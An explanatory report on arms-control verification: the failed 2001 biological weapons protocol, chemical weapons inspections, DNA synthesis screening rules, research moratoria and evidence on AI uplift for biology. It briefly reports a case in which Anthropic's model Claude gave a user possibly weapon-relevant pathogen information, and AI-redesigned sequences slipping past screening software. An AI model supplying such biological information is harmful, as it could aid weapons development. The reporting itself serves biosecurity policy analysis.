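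In May 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, also accused Germany of military biological work in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* treats Germany's failure to submit an annual report in 2026, its first in 40 years, as reinforcing the suspicion. That is weak evidence, since about 40% of the parties submitted nothing for 2024. In September Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called for a binding protocol with effective verification, which the parties had tried and failed to agree on by 2001. The Russian defence ministry institutes that American and British officials asked to see in the 1990s are still closed to them.

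## Attempts to verify the ban on biological weapons

The binding protocol that Lavrov called for in September 2026 is an old idea. Experts studied how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention in 1992 and 1993, and diplomats had an almost complete text by 2001, when the United States rejected it. The Convention still has no inspectors. Its parties are supposed to file annual reports, but many do not. They also have a support office of four people and a UN investigation procedure that nobody has yet applied to a biological attack. Since 2023 a working group has been trying to agree on stronger measures.

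### The draft protocol

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, VEREX, to examine verification measures on scientific and technical grounds. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some, such as reading scientific journals, tracking equipment exports or taking satellite pictures, can be done without a visit. Others require inspectors to enter a laboratory and interview staff, audit records, take samples or look for medical signs that workers have handled a pathogen. VEREX concluded that no single measure was reliable enough, but that combinations could be useful. For example, a satellite picture might reveal a large fermentation plant, while purchase records and interviews would help to show what it made.

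A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to turn these ideas into a legal text. The group began work in 1995, and in March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a full draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have created an international organisation with its own inspectors.

Each state would declare its biodefence programme, its high-containment laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites that worked with dangerous organisms. Inspectors would then visit a random selection of these sites to check that the declarations were accurate. A visit would not imply an accusation, and the host would control how much the visitors saw. The organisation could make up to 120 visits of all kinds a year.

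A state that suspected a violation could also ask for a challenge investigation, either of a facility or of an unusual outbreak. A facility investigation would go ahead only if a majority of the executive council members who voted approved it.

Suppose that states declare 1,000 sites, that all 120 visits are random, and that visitors have a 30% chance of noticing something wrong at a site that secretly makes weapons. The chance of catching that site in a given year is

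120/1,000 × 0.30 = 3.6%,

and over ten years it is 1 − 0.964¹⁰ ≈ 31%. A state that left the site off its declaration would face no random visits there at all. It would risk exposure only if someone found out about the site and asked for an investigation.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no amendments would change this. He argued that the protocol would not help judge whether a state was complying with the ban and would do little to deter cheating. He also said it would put at risk biodefence secrets and the confidential information of drug and biotechnology companies. The United States also worried about export controls, because some countries wanted the protocol to loosen them.

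Supporters of the draft, including the European Union, replied that its purpose was to make cheating riskier and more expensive, since no inspection system could catch every cheater. They said hosts could protect secrets by covering equipment or restricting a visitor's route, as chemical companies already did during inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Critics of the American position added that US negotiators had pushed for weaker visits and then complained that the draft was weak.

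In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Washington was claiming that catching a cheater would require more openness than its laboratories could safely allow. Its concern for secrecy was real. Within weeks, journalists revealed biodefence projects that the United States had left out of its annual declarations, but this also gave other governments a good reason to want visits.

Experience in Iraq supports both sides of the debate over verification. When UN inspectors visited the Al Hakam plant in 1991, after the Gulf War, Iraq told them that the plant was for making animal feed. The inspectors did not have a convincing case against Iraq until 1995. By then they had learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, in which laboratories culture bacteria, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.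 In August, after a senior official defected, it also admitted that it had filled weapons with them.

The inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers than the protocol would have granted, and they still took four years to find the biological weapons programme. They succeeded by using the kind of combination of measures that VEREX had recommended.

The United States was right that the protocol would rarely expose a determined cheater, but this was a weaker argument for having no protocol at all. If Russia had joined, it would have had to declare the military institutes it never opened to British and American officials, and either admit visitors or refuse them in front of every other party.

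The American refusal ended the talks because the group worked by consensus, but other governments might have blocked the text anyway. Several developing countries wanted fewer restrictions on trade in biological equipment. Russia wanted lists of organisms and threshold quantities, which could have narrowed Article I's purpose-based ban. In December 2001 the United States also tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, but other parties refused. The mandate still formally exists 25 years later, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) leaves it in place.

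### Inspecting the chemical industry

By 2001 inspectors were already checking compliance with a similar ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Like the biological treaty, it bans by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state has it for a permitted purpose and in an amount suited to it. But the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what companies report and where inspectors look.

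| Schedule | Examples | Peaceful uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Very few; each state may hold no more than one tonne |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Some, such as inks and dyes |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale industry, such as plastics |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical reports it to its government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In a normal year, OPCW inspectors make more than 200 visits to industrial plants. They compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and can take samples to check that a plant is not making undeclared chemicals. The treaty also lets member states request a challenge inspection of any site, but none did in its first 25 years.

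Eight countries declared stockpiles of chemical weapons totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and OPCW inspectors watched their destruction. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Both countries finished years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of 2012.

Inspectors could confirm the destruction of only what states had declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. According to international investigators, Syrian forces nevertheless used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine in Douma in 2018, which Syria denied. Chlorine is not on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals because cities use it to purify water, but the convention still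 bans its use as a weapon.

Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team that had blamed the Syrian government for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. OPCW members then voted in 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia could not veto either decision, but neither punished Syria much.

Routine inspections are even less useful against poisonings, because an assassin needs only a few grams of a nerve agent, far too little to show up in a chemical plant's records. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Less than six months earlier, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. OPCW laboratories identified the poison, and in 2020 they found a similar one in samples from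 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denied responsibility in both cases. OPCW members responded to the Salisbury attack by adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

### Biology and politics

Part of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons treaties comes from the weapons themselves. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and inspectors can weigh it and watch it being burned. A state could destroy all but one vial of its anthrax bacteria and regrow the stock within weeks, so verified destruction would reassure its rivals much less.

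Biological samples are also harder to interpret than chemical ones. Sarin does not occur in nature, so traces of it at a factory need an explanation. Anthrax bacteria live in soil in many parts of the world, and a laboratory may keep them to develop a vaccine. A state that knew inspectors were coming could sterilise its tanks in hours, although it might not remove every trace of DNA.

Politics explains the remaining differences between the chemical and biological weapons treaties. American chemical companies helped work out the rules for chemical inspections and lobbied for the chemical treaty, while the American drug industry opposed routine visits under the biological one. The OPCW's members can decide by a two-thirds vote when they disagree, which is how they gained the power to name attackers despite Russia's opposition. Under the biological treaty, a single government can block a decision.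 The Biological Weapons Convention could be given compulsory declarations, a permanent staff or a voting rule without any new science.

Challenge inspections for chemical weapons suggest that biology is not the only obstacle to verification. States have a legal right to demand an inspection of a suspected chemical site, where samples would be relatively easy to interpret, but they have avoided using it. A government that accuses a rival may have to reveal secret intelligence, may turn out to be wrong and may face a counter-demand. States would probably have been reluctant to demand inspections under the biological protocol for the same reasons.

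### Annual returns and a staff of four

The parties exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, instead of declarations that inspectors could check. They agreed to do this in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The reports cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Each calendar year's report is due by 15 April of the following year.

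The number of confidence-building returns filed by states has risen for most of the past decade, to 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a meeting report by the analyst Richard Guthrie. The Convention's support office had received 108 returns for 2025 by 12 September of that year, according to the UN background document *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. Even the record of 113 represents only about 60% of the parties. The public can read a return only if the state that filed it agrees, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' web page *CBM Report Submissions* (2026).

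Guthrie notes broad agreement that the returns are not detailed enough to judge compliance. Nobody is responsible for checking them either. They are still somewhat useful because a government that fills in the forms has to find out what its own laboratories are doing, and a false return gives other states something specific to challenge. But governments discussing whether to add questions have to consider that fewer states might then fill in the forms.

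The Implementation Support Unit in Geneva collects the returns and organises the parties' meetings. It had three staff members when the parties created it in 2006 and has four now, while the OPCW employs about 500 people. The unit's mandate is administrative, so its staff do not carry out investigations.

### Two ways to investigate

Since the 1980s the UN Secretary-General has been able to send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons if a member state asks. The Security Council does not have to approve, so none of its five permanent members can veto the decision, but the experts need permission to enter the country. Experts sent to Syria under this mechanism in 2013 confirmed that attackers had fired sarin near Damascus. The mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so a state that suspected a secret laboratory could not use it to get inspectors inside.

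On 20 October 2026 Russia and 17 other states, including China and Iran, asked the Secretary-General to organise a review of the mechanism's rules. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that they pointed out that the core principles and procedures had not changed since the General Assembly approved them in 1990. This is a fair point, since scientists can now read an organism's genes far faster than in 1990. But if other governments agree to a review, they risk reopening the question of who can start an investigation. Russia and China have a veto over investigations under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention but not over the Secretary-General's. Agreeing to change only the laboratory methods would carry much less of this risk.

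In 2022 Russia used the Convention's procedures to pursue its complaint about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. It first requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V, which took place in September and ended without an agreed conclusion. In October it complained to the Security Council and proposed that a commission of the Council's members investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

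The ten abstentions suggest that Russia had not convinced governments outside the dispute. But those governments had no neutral body that could visit the laboratories and report what was there. Under the draft protocol of 2001, Russia could have asked professional inspectors to investigate, but it would have had to accept the same procedure for its own institutes.

### The working group

The United States moved back towards the subject at a meeting in 2021, when it proposed a working group on measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", as CBW Events (2022) reported. The Review Conference of 2022 set one up with a broader mandate. Its seven subjects are:

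- cooperation and assistance in peaceful biology
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national laws and other national measures
- help for states exposed to danger by a violation
- organisation, institutions and money

The group's draft report of October 2025 recommended two new bodies, one to organise scientific cooperation and one to advise on new technology. It would also have raised the support unit's staff from four to seven. On verification, it recommended a further working group to consider compulsory declarations, on-site and remote checks, ways to investigate accusations and possibly a new organisation. That group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. By adopting the draft, the parties would therefore agree to about five more years of discussion, which might not lead to any verification.

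Russia calls for a legally binding protocol, but it and Iran were the two states that had raised objections in the working group's recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). At their December 2025 annual meeting, which manages the group's work, the parties could not agree on a programme or rules of procedure, and the meeting ended on the first of its three planned days (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). CBW Events (2025) reported that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia's position.

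The parties had hoped the working group would finish by the end of 2025. When it did not, they added a session in February 2026 and shortened the August one to a week. Early in the August session, delegations refused to confirm passages that their own diplomats had accepted in informal talks, and the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sent them home early to "think about if they want to be serious". The United States raised questions about the words "legally binding". It also objected to letting donors that are not parties to the Convention, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for scientific cooperation. The Netherlands said it would probably not contribute if the EU could not.

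The hardest dispute was over transfer controls, the rules by which a government can refuse to export fermenters, organisms or know-how. Some importing countries believe refusals breach their rights under Article X and want a way to challenge them, which exporting countries resist. They also disagree about economic sanctions for the same reasons. By the end of the week, the delegates had agreed on part of one paragraph on transfers by referring to what earlier conferences had said, but the rest of the paragraph was still open.

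Both sides have a reasonable case. Refusing to sell is one of the few ways to slow a suspected weapons programme when no inspector can look at it, but a vaccine maker that is refused a fermenter has no neutral body to prove its good intentions to. Inspections could help both sides, because an importer that accepted visits would be a safer customer. The dispute over transfers and the lack of verification make each other worse.

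When the session closed on 21 August, the support unit calculated that delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). This figure overstates how close they were to success, because delegations agreed to each paragraph only on condition that they would later accept the whole text, and they had left some of the most difficult questions until last. If ten disputes remained, each with an independent 90% chance of being settled, the chance of settling them all would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

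The working group's final session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention tenth session*. As of 4 December, the group had not adopted a report. The annual meeting will follow from 14 to 16 December and should set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. Using it would avoid the argument over Article X, because the Protocol has no equivalent article. But the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would be a poor basis for checking whether states were making them.

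### Verification by AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing an AI verification system. He described the idea in only a few sentences and did not say what data the system would use, who would run it, how accurate it would have to be or what should happen if it flagged a possible violation.

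*The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay by Malone in a personal newsletter, reports that the State Department has since described specific uses for AI at meetings in Geneva. It lists six kinds of monitoring that AI could combine, including searches of scientific papers, records of equipment and DNA purchases, sensors that sample air and water, and the tracing of money. The list is a commentator's outline, not an official specification. It resembles VEREX's list of measures that need no site visit, with the addition of software that could read far more data than the experts of 1993 could have handled.

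Suppose the system watches 10,000 facilities, of which 5 work on weapons. It correctly flags 95% of the illicit facilities and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones. It then produces

5 × 0.95 ≈ 5 true alarms and 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false ones.

About 2.3% of the flagged facilities are illicit, so a government that treated each alarm as proof would accuse roughly 40 innocent facilities for every guilty one. To make half the alarms correct without missing more violations, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.05%.

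The AI's alarms would still help inspectors. A random visit would find an illicit facility one time in 2,000, while a visit to a flagged facility would find one about one time in 43. With 120 visits a year, the number in the draft protocol, inspectors could visit every flagged facility in less than two years. But the Convention has no inspectors, and a state could simply deny an alarm that nobody could investigate.

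A second check could also reduce the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, both checks would flag about 4.5 illicit facilities and 4 innocent ones. In practice the two checks would often make the same mistake, because a secret military vaccine laboratory might look suspicious in both its purchases and its publications.

The 95% figure is optimistic. Developers would have few confirmed weapons programmes to train or test the system on, and the best-documented ones, in the Soviet Union and Iraq, are more than 30 years old. A state could also buy equipment through front companies, keep its scientists from publishing or supply false records. Russia and China would have little reason to trust alarms from an American system unless they could examine its data and methods, but doing so would show them what to hide.

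## Rules for DNA synthesis and dangerous biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention does not limit research with a peaceful purpose, even if the research could produce a dangerous organism. Since 1974, scientists, research funders and companies have made their own rules for some of this work. Compliance has been highest when few laboratories could do the work, waiting did them little harm, and a funder could punish anyone who went ahead. None of these conditions holds for the sale of made-to-order DNA, and governments are now turning voluntary checks on these sales into law.

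### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in some rodents, into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to halt experiments that added new toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes to bacteria, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

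The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and many experiments also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into rules for the scientists it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the risks came to look smaller than people had feared.

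There is no known breach of the 1974 halt. Only a few laboratories had mastered the technique, and several of their leaders had signed the letter. A meeting to reconsider the halt was already planned, so waiting would delay a scientist's work by only a few months. Compliance with the NIH rules that followed was good but imperfect. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory racing to copy the insulin gene admitted using material the NIH had not yet certified. The NIH could enforce its rules by withdrawing funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his grants.

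The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret programme that would use the techniques under discussion to make weapons. The conference's rules governed open laboratories, where colleagues and funders could see what a scientist was doing.

### Bird flu and gene-edited babies

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 a group of 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced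 a special review for the riskiest projects.

These pauses did not produce the kind of agreement reached at Asilomar, because scientists disagreed about whether the work should happen at all. Supporters thought it could give warning of dangerous strains, while critics feared that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. Safer laboratories could only partly resolve this disagreement.

The Trump administration sided with the critics. Its policy of 28 July 2026 prohibits seven categories of gain-of-function research, including experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, according to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) by Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such work. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that some research is too risky to pursue, as Nextgov reported in *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring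 AI dangers* (2026). The policy also covers US-funded research abroad, but it generally allows work done purely on computers.

In 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke this norm. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret, and several scientists who knew of his plans did not report them. Chinese and foreign researchers condemned him within days, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. The norm did not prevent his experiment, but the reaction made another attempt much riskier for scientists, at least in China.

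### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from one form of amino acid, and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would use the reversed forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against creating mirror bacteria. Some had previously worked towards making them. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not infect them. If the bacteria escaped, they might spread widely and be impossible to recall. The scientists asked funders not to support the creation of mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe.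 They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly, so they could be used as long-lasting drugs.

Others have since taken up the warning. In February 2025 participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium the same year. Wain-Hobson reports that a footnote in the American policy of July 2026 adds the creation of mirror organisms to the prohibited research.

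This norm has good prospects for now. The scientists who issued the warning thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has to give up a product or a lead over a rival. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to forbid. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help chemists make drugs but also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. And some of the leading work on mirror molecules takes place in China, where American funding rules have little effect.

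### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists rarely make long stretches of DNA themselves. They send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. In 2006, journalists bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted them properly. Leading companies began screening orders over the next few years.

Suppliers screen DNA orders by using software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking who the customer is and whether they work at a real institution. If the software flags a "sequence of concern", an employee asks what the DNA is for and decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. Many flagged orders are legitimate, since vaccine developers need to work with parts of dangerous viruses. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent rules share this tiered approach,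 in which suppliers identify every customer but ask for proof of legitimate use only when the sequence is worrying.

The software needs regular updates. In October 2025 researchers reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past it in computer tests, but did not show that the designs would have been dangerous. Screening companies had released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

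The main rules differ more in their legal force than in the checks they describe.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Industry protocol | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium | None in law |
| ISO 20688-2 (2024) | Producers that adopt the standard | None in law |
| US policy (November 2026) | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | Loss of funding |
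| UK guidance (October 2024) | All suppliers and users, voluntarily | None |
| EU Biotech Act (proposed December 2025) | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue |
| China | No national screening rules | None |

The industry consortium's protocol sets common rules for matching sequences, escalating doubtful orders and keeping records. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard mostly covers quality, such as purity and yield, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that it also includes instructions for producers to screen sequences and customers. Under the British guidance, suppliers should have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

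Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the EU is likely to adopt its law in 2027. They add that large Chinese suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke, have joined the industry consortium and say they screen. Most countries can punish a supplier only under export controls, which apply when it ships dangerous sequences abroad without a licence.

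### The American framework and its replacement

The United States issued voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) strengthened it with the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which let scientists with federal life-science grants buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. But President Trump had revoked the executive order behind it that January, and on 5 May he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

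They missed the deadline by 15 months. Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in June that more than 400 days had passed without a known replacement. In August, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported, citing the Washington Post, that there was still no new version. By the end of the Biden administration, about 30 people had worked on biosecurity at the White House. Under Trump, there had been times when nobody there worked on it full-time.

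The replacement came on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- Federally funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters.
- They must report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.
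- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The largest change is in who checks that suppliers comply. The 2024 framework relied mainly on the suppliers' own statements. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

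The requirements come into force in stages until October 2027. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US issues new rules on synthetic DNA") that Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the job. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening one measure among many and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

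Privately funded laboratories and individuals remain outside the policy, and a later president could withdraw it. Two bills in Congress would help close the gap. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support is more telling than the AI companies', since DNA suppliers would bear most of the burden. Manufacturers that already screen would gain because their competitors would have to pay for screening too, though Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can also entrench large firms at the expense of small ones.

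### Why one unscreened supplier matters

Companies with roughly 80% of the world's capacity for making DNA voluntarily screen orders, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and most of those that don't are probably small.

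The second figure matters more for safety, because a buyer needs only one supplier. Suppose that nine suppliers in ten screen, and that each of the nine stops 95% of dangerous orders. If the buyer chooses a supplier at random, the chance of stopping the order is

0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 86%.

If the buyer knows which supplier does not screen, the chance that screening catches the order falls to zero. The last supplier to start screening therefore adds far more protection than the first. The difference is less stark in practice, because a buyer also needs laboratory skill and may have to get past customs and export controls.

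A supplier that does not screen orders can win sales by charging less and delivering faster, while the public bears the risk. This discourages its competitors from spending more on screening. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, estimated that each pound Britain spent on screening would save £3.50 in losses, although any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how likely an attack is.

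American customers buy about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a screening rule covering the whole American market could reach about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. This argument is weaker for suppliers with no American customers. Zakaria and colleagues suggest giving those suppliers cheap software and simple checklists first, since a supplier with no biosecurity staff may give up if the initial standard is too high.

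### Does AI make biological weapons easier to build?

The best direct test so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that modelled the work of making a virus. One group could use AI chatbots and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

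With so few successes, the trial could not show that AI has no effect. It would probably have failed to detect even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded, against 55% without AI, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect on beginners from the models of mid-2025.

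It is weaker evidence about newer models. Homeland Security News Wire reports that researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations from a 2025 laboratory study, apparently the same one, and found that the chatbots frequently gave wrong advice. More accurate models might help more if bad advice was part of the reason AI did not help, but they would make less difference if the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill.

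AI companies say that their models' biological abilities have continued to grow, and OpenAI has briefed the White House and several agencies on the risks. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, for the first time, documented cases of misuse that could support the development of a biological weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* recounts one case in which Anthropic's model Claude gave a user information because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen. Such work can be entirely innocent, so Anthropic's report shows how hard it is to judge intent from a conversation, though not that anyone came closer to a weapon.

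The evidence that AI can help experts is firmer. In August 2026 a study in Science described 16 working viruses with genomes designed by AI, all of which infect only bacteria. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it cut the cost of producing a test protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. These results suggest that, for now, AI may help well-equipped teams more than beginners. The danger from states and large organisations may therefore have grown faster than the danger from lone amateurs, whom DNA screening is best able to stop.

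### An agreement on AI and biological weapons

Calls for an international agreement have grown with these results. James Lewis, a technology policy analyst, thinks these calls are detached from reality. In his view, an agreement would need a shared fear, like the one the Cuban missile crisis created, and a shared belief that governments must act on it. It would also need few participants, because each additional one makes a deal harder to reach. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) sees little sign that China or Russia wants serious talks. He warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress, and doubts that anyone could check compliance from a distance, because even brewery equipment can grow bacteria.

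Lewis also argues that AI does not change the main reason states avoid biological weapons, which is that the weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He overstates his case when he writes that nobody has used them beyond a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001. But the difficulties he describes are real, and states' long failure to agree on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention supports him.

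The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, urged Trump and Xi in September 2026 to start work on the problem at once. It argues that rivals tend to assume the worst of each other, and that suspicion in one field spreads to others. If the United States seeks superiority in AI and shuts China out, Chinese leaders may suspect that it also wants new biological weapons, and may prepare their own. The Soviet Union may have expanded its anthrax production partly because it misjudged the United States in a similar way. There is no public evidence that Chinese leaders think this way now, but talks are an easy way to find out.

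Lewis has the better case on a formal treaty, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative on talks. DNA screening may be the most promising subject for those talks, as ChinaTalk argues, and the two governments could raise it in the AI dialogue they announced in September. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Its leading AI models perform about as well as Western ones on tests of dual-use biology, but they have weaker safeguards and are more often free to download, so checks on physical DNA matter even more in China.

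Screening also avoids the dilemma faced by the two states deciding whether to build a missile. A state that makes its own suppliers screen is safer even if its rival does nothing, because a pandemic could start at home. China could therefore act without trusting the United States, though both would gain more if both acted. Cooperation could start with the new American policy, under which Chinese companies will need approved screening to sell to federally funded laboratories. The two governments could discuss whether NIST would accept a system tested in China.

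## Negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva

A rule that a person must approve every strike may be harder for a state to adopt alone than DNA screening, because an enemy without the rule can attack faster. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In November 2026 they agreed to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years, but they did not agree on whether it should be legally binding.

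An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. Its user may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Such weapons do not need AI. Warships have long carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and the Israeli Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it.

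### The ban on blinding lasers

The Convention is a framework to which governments add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

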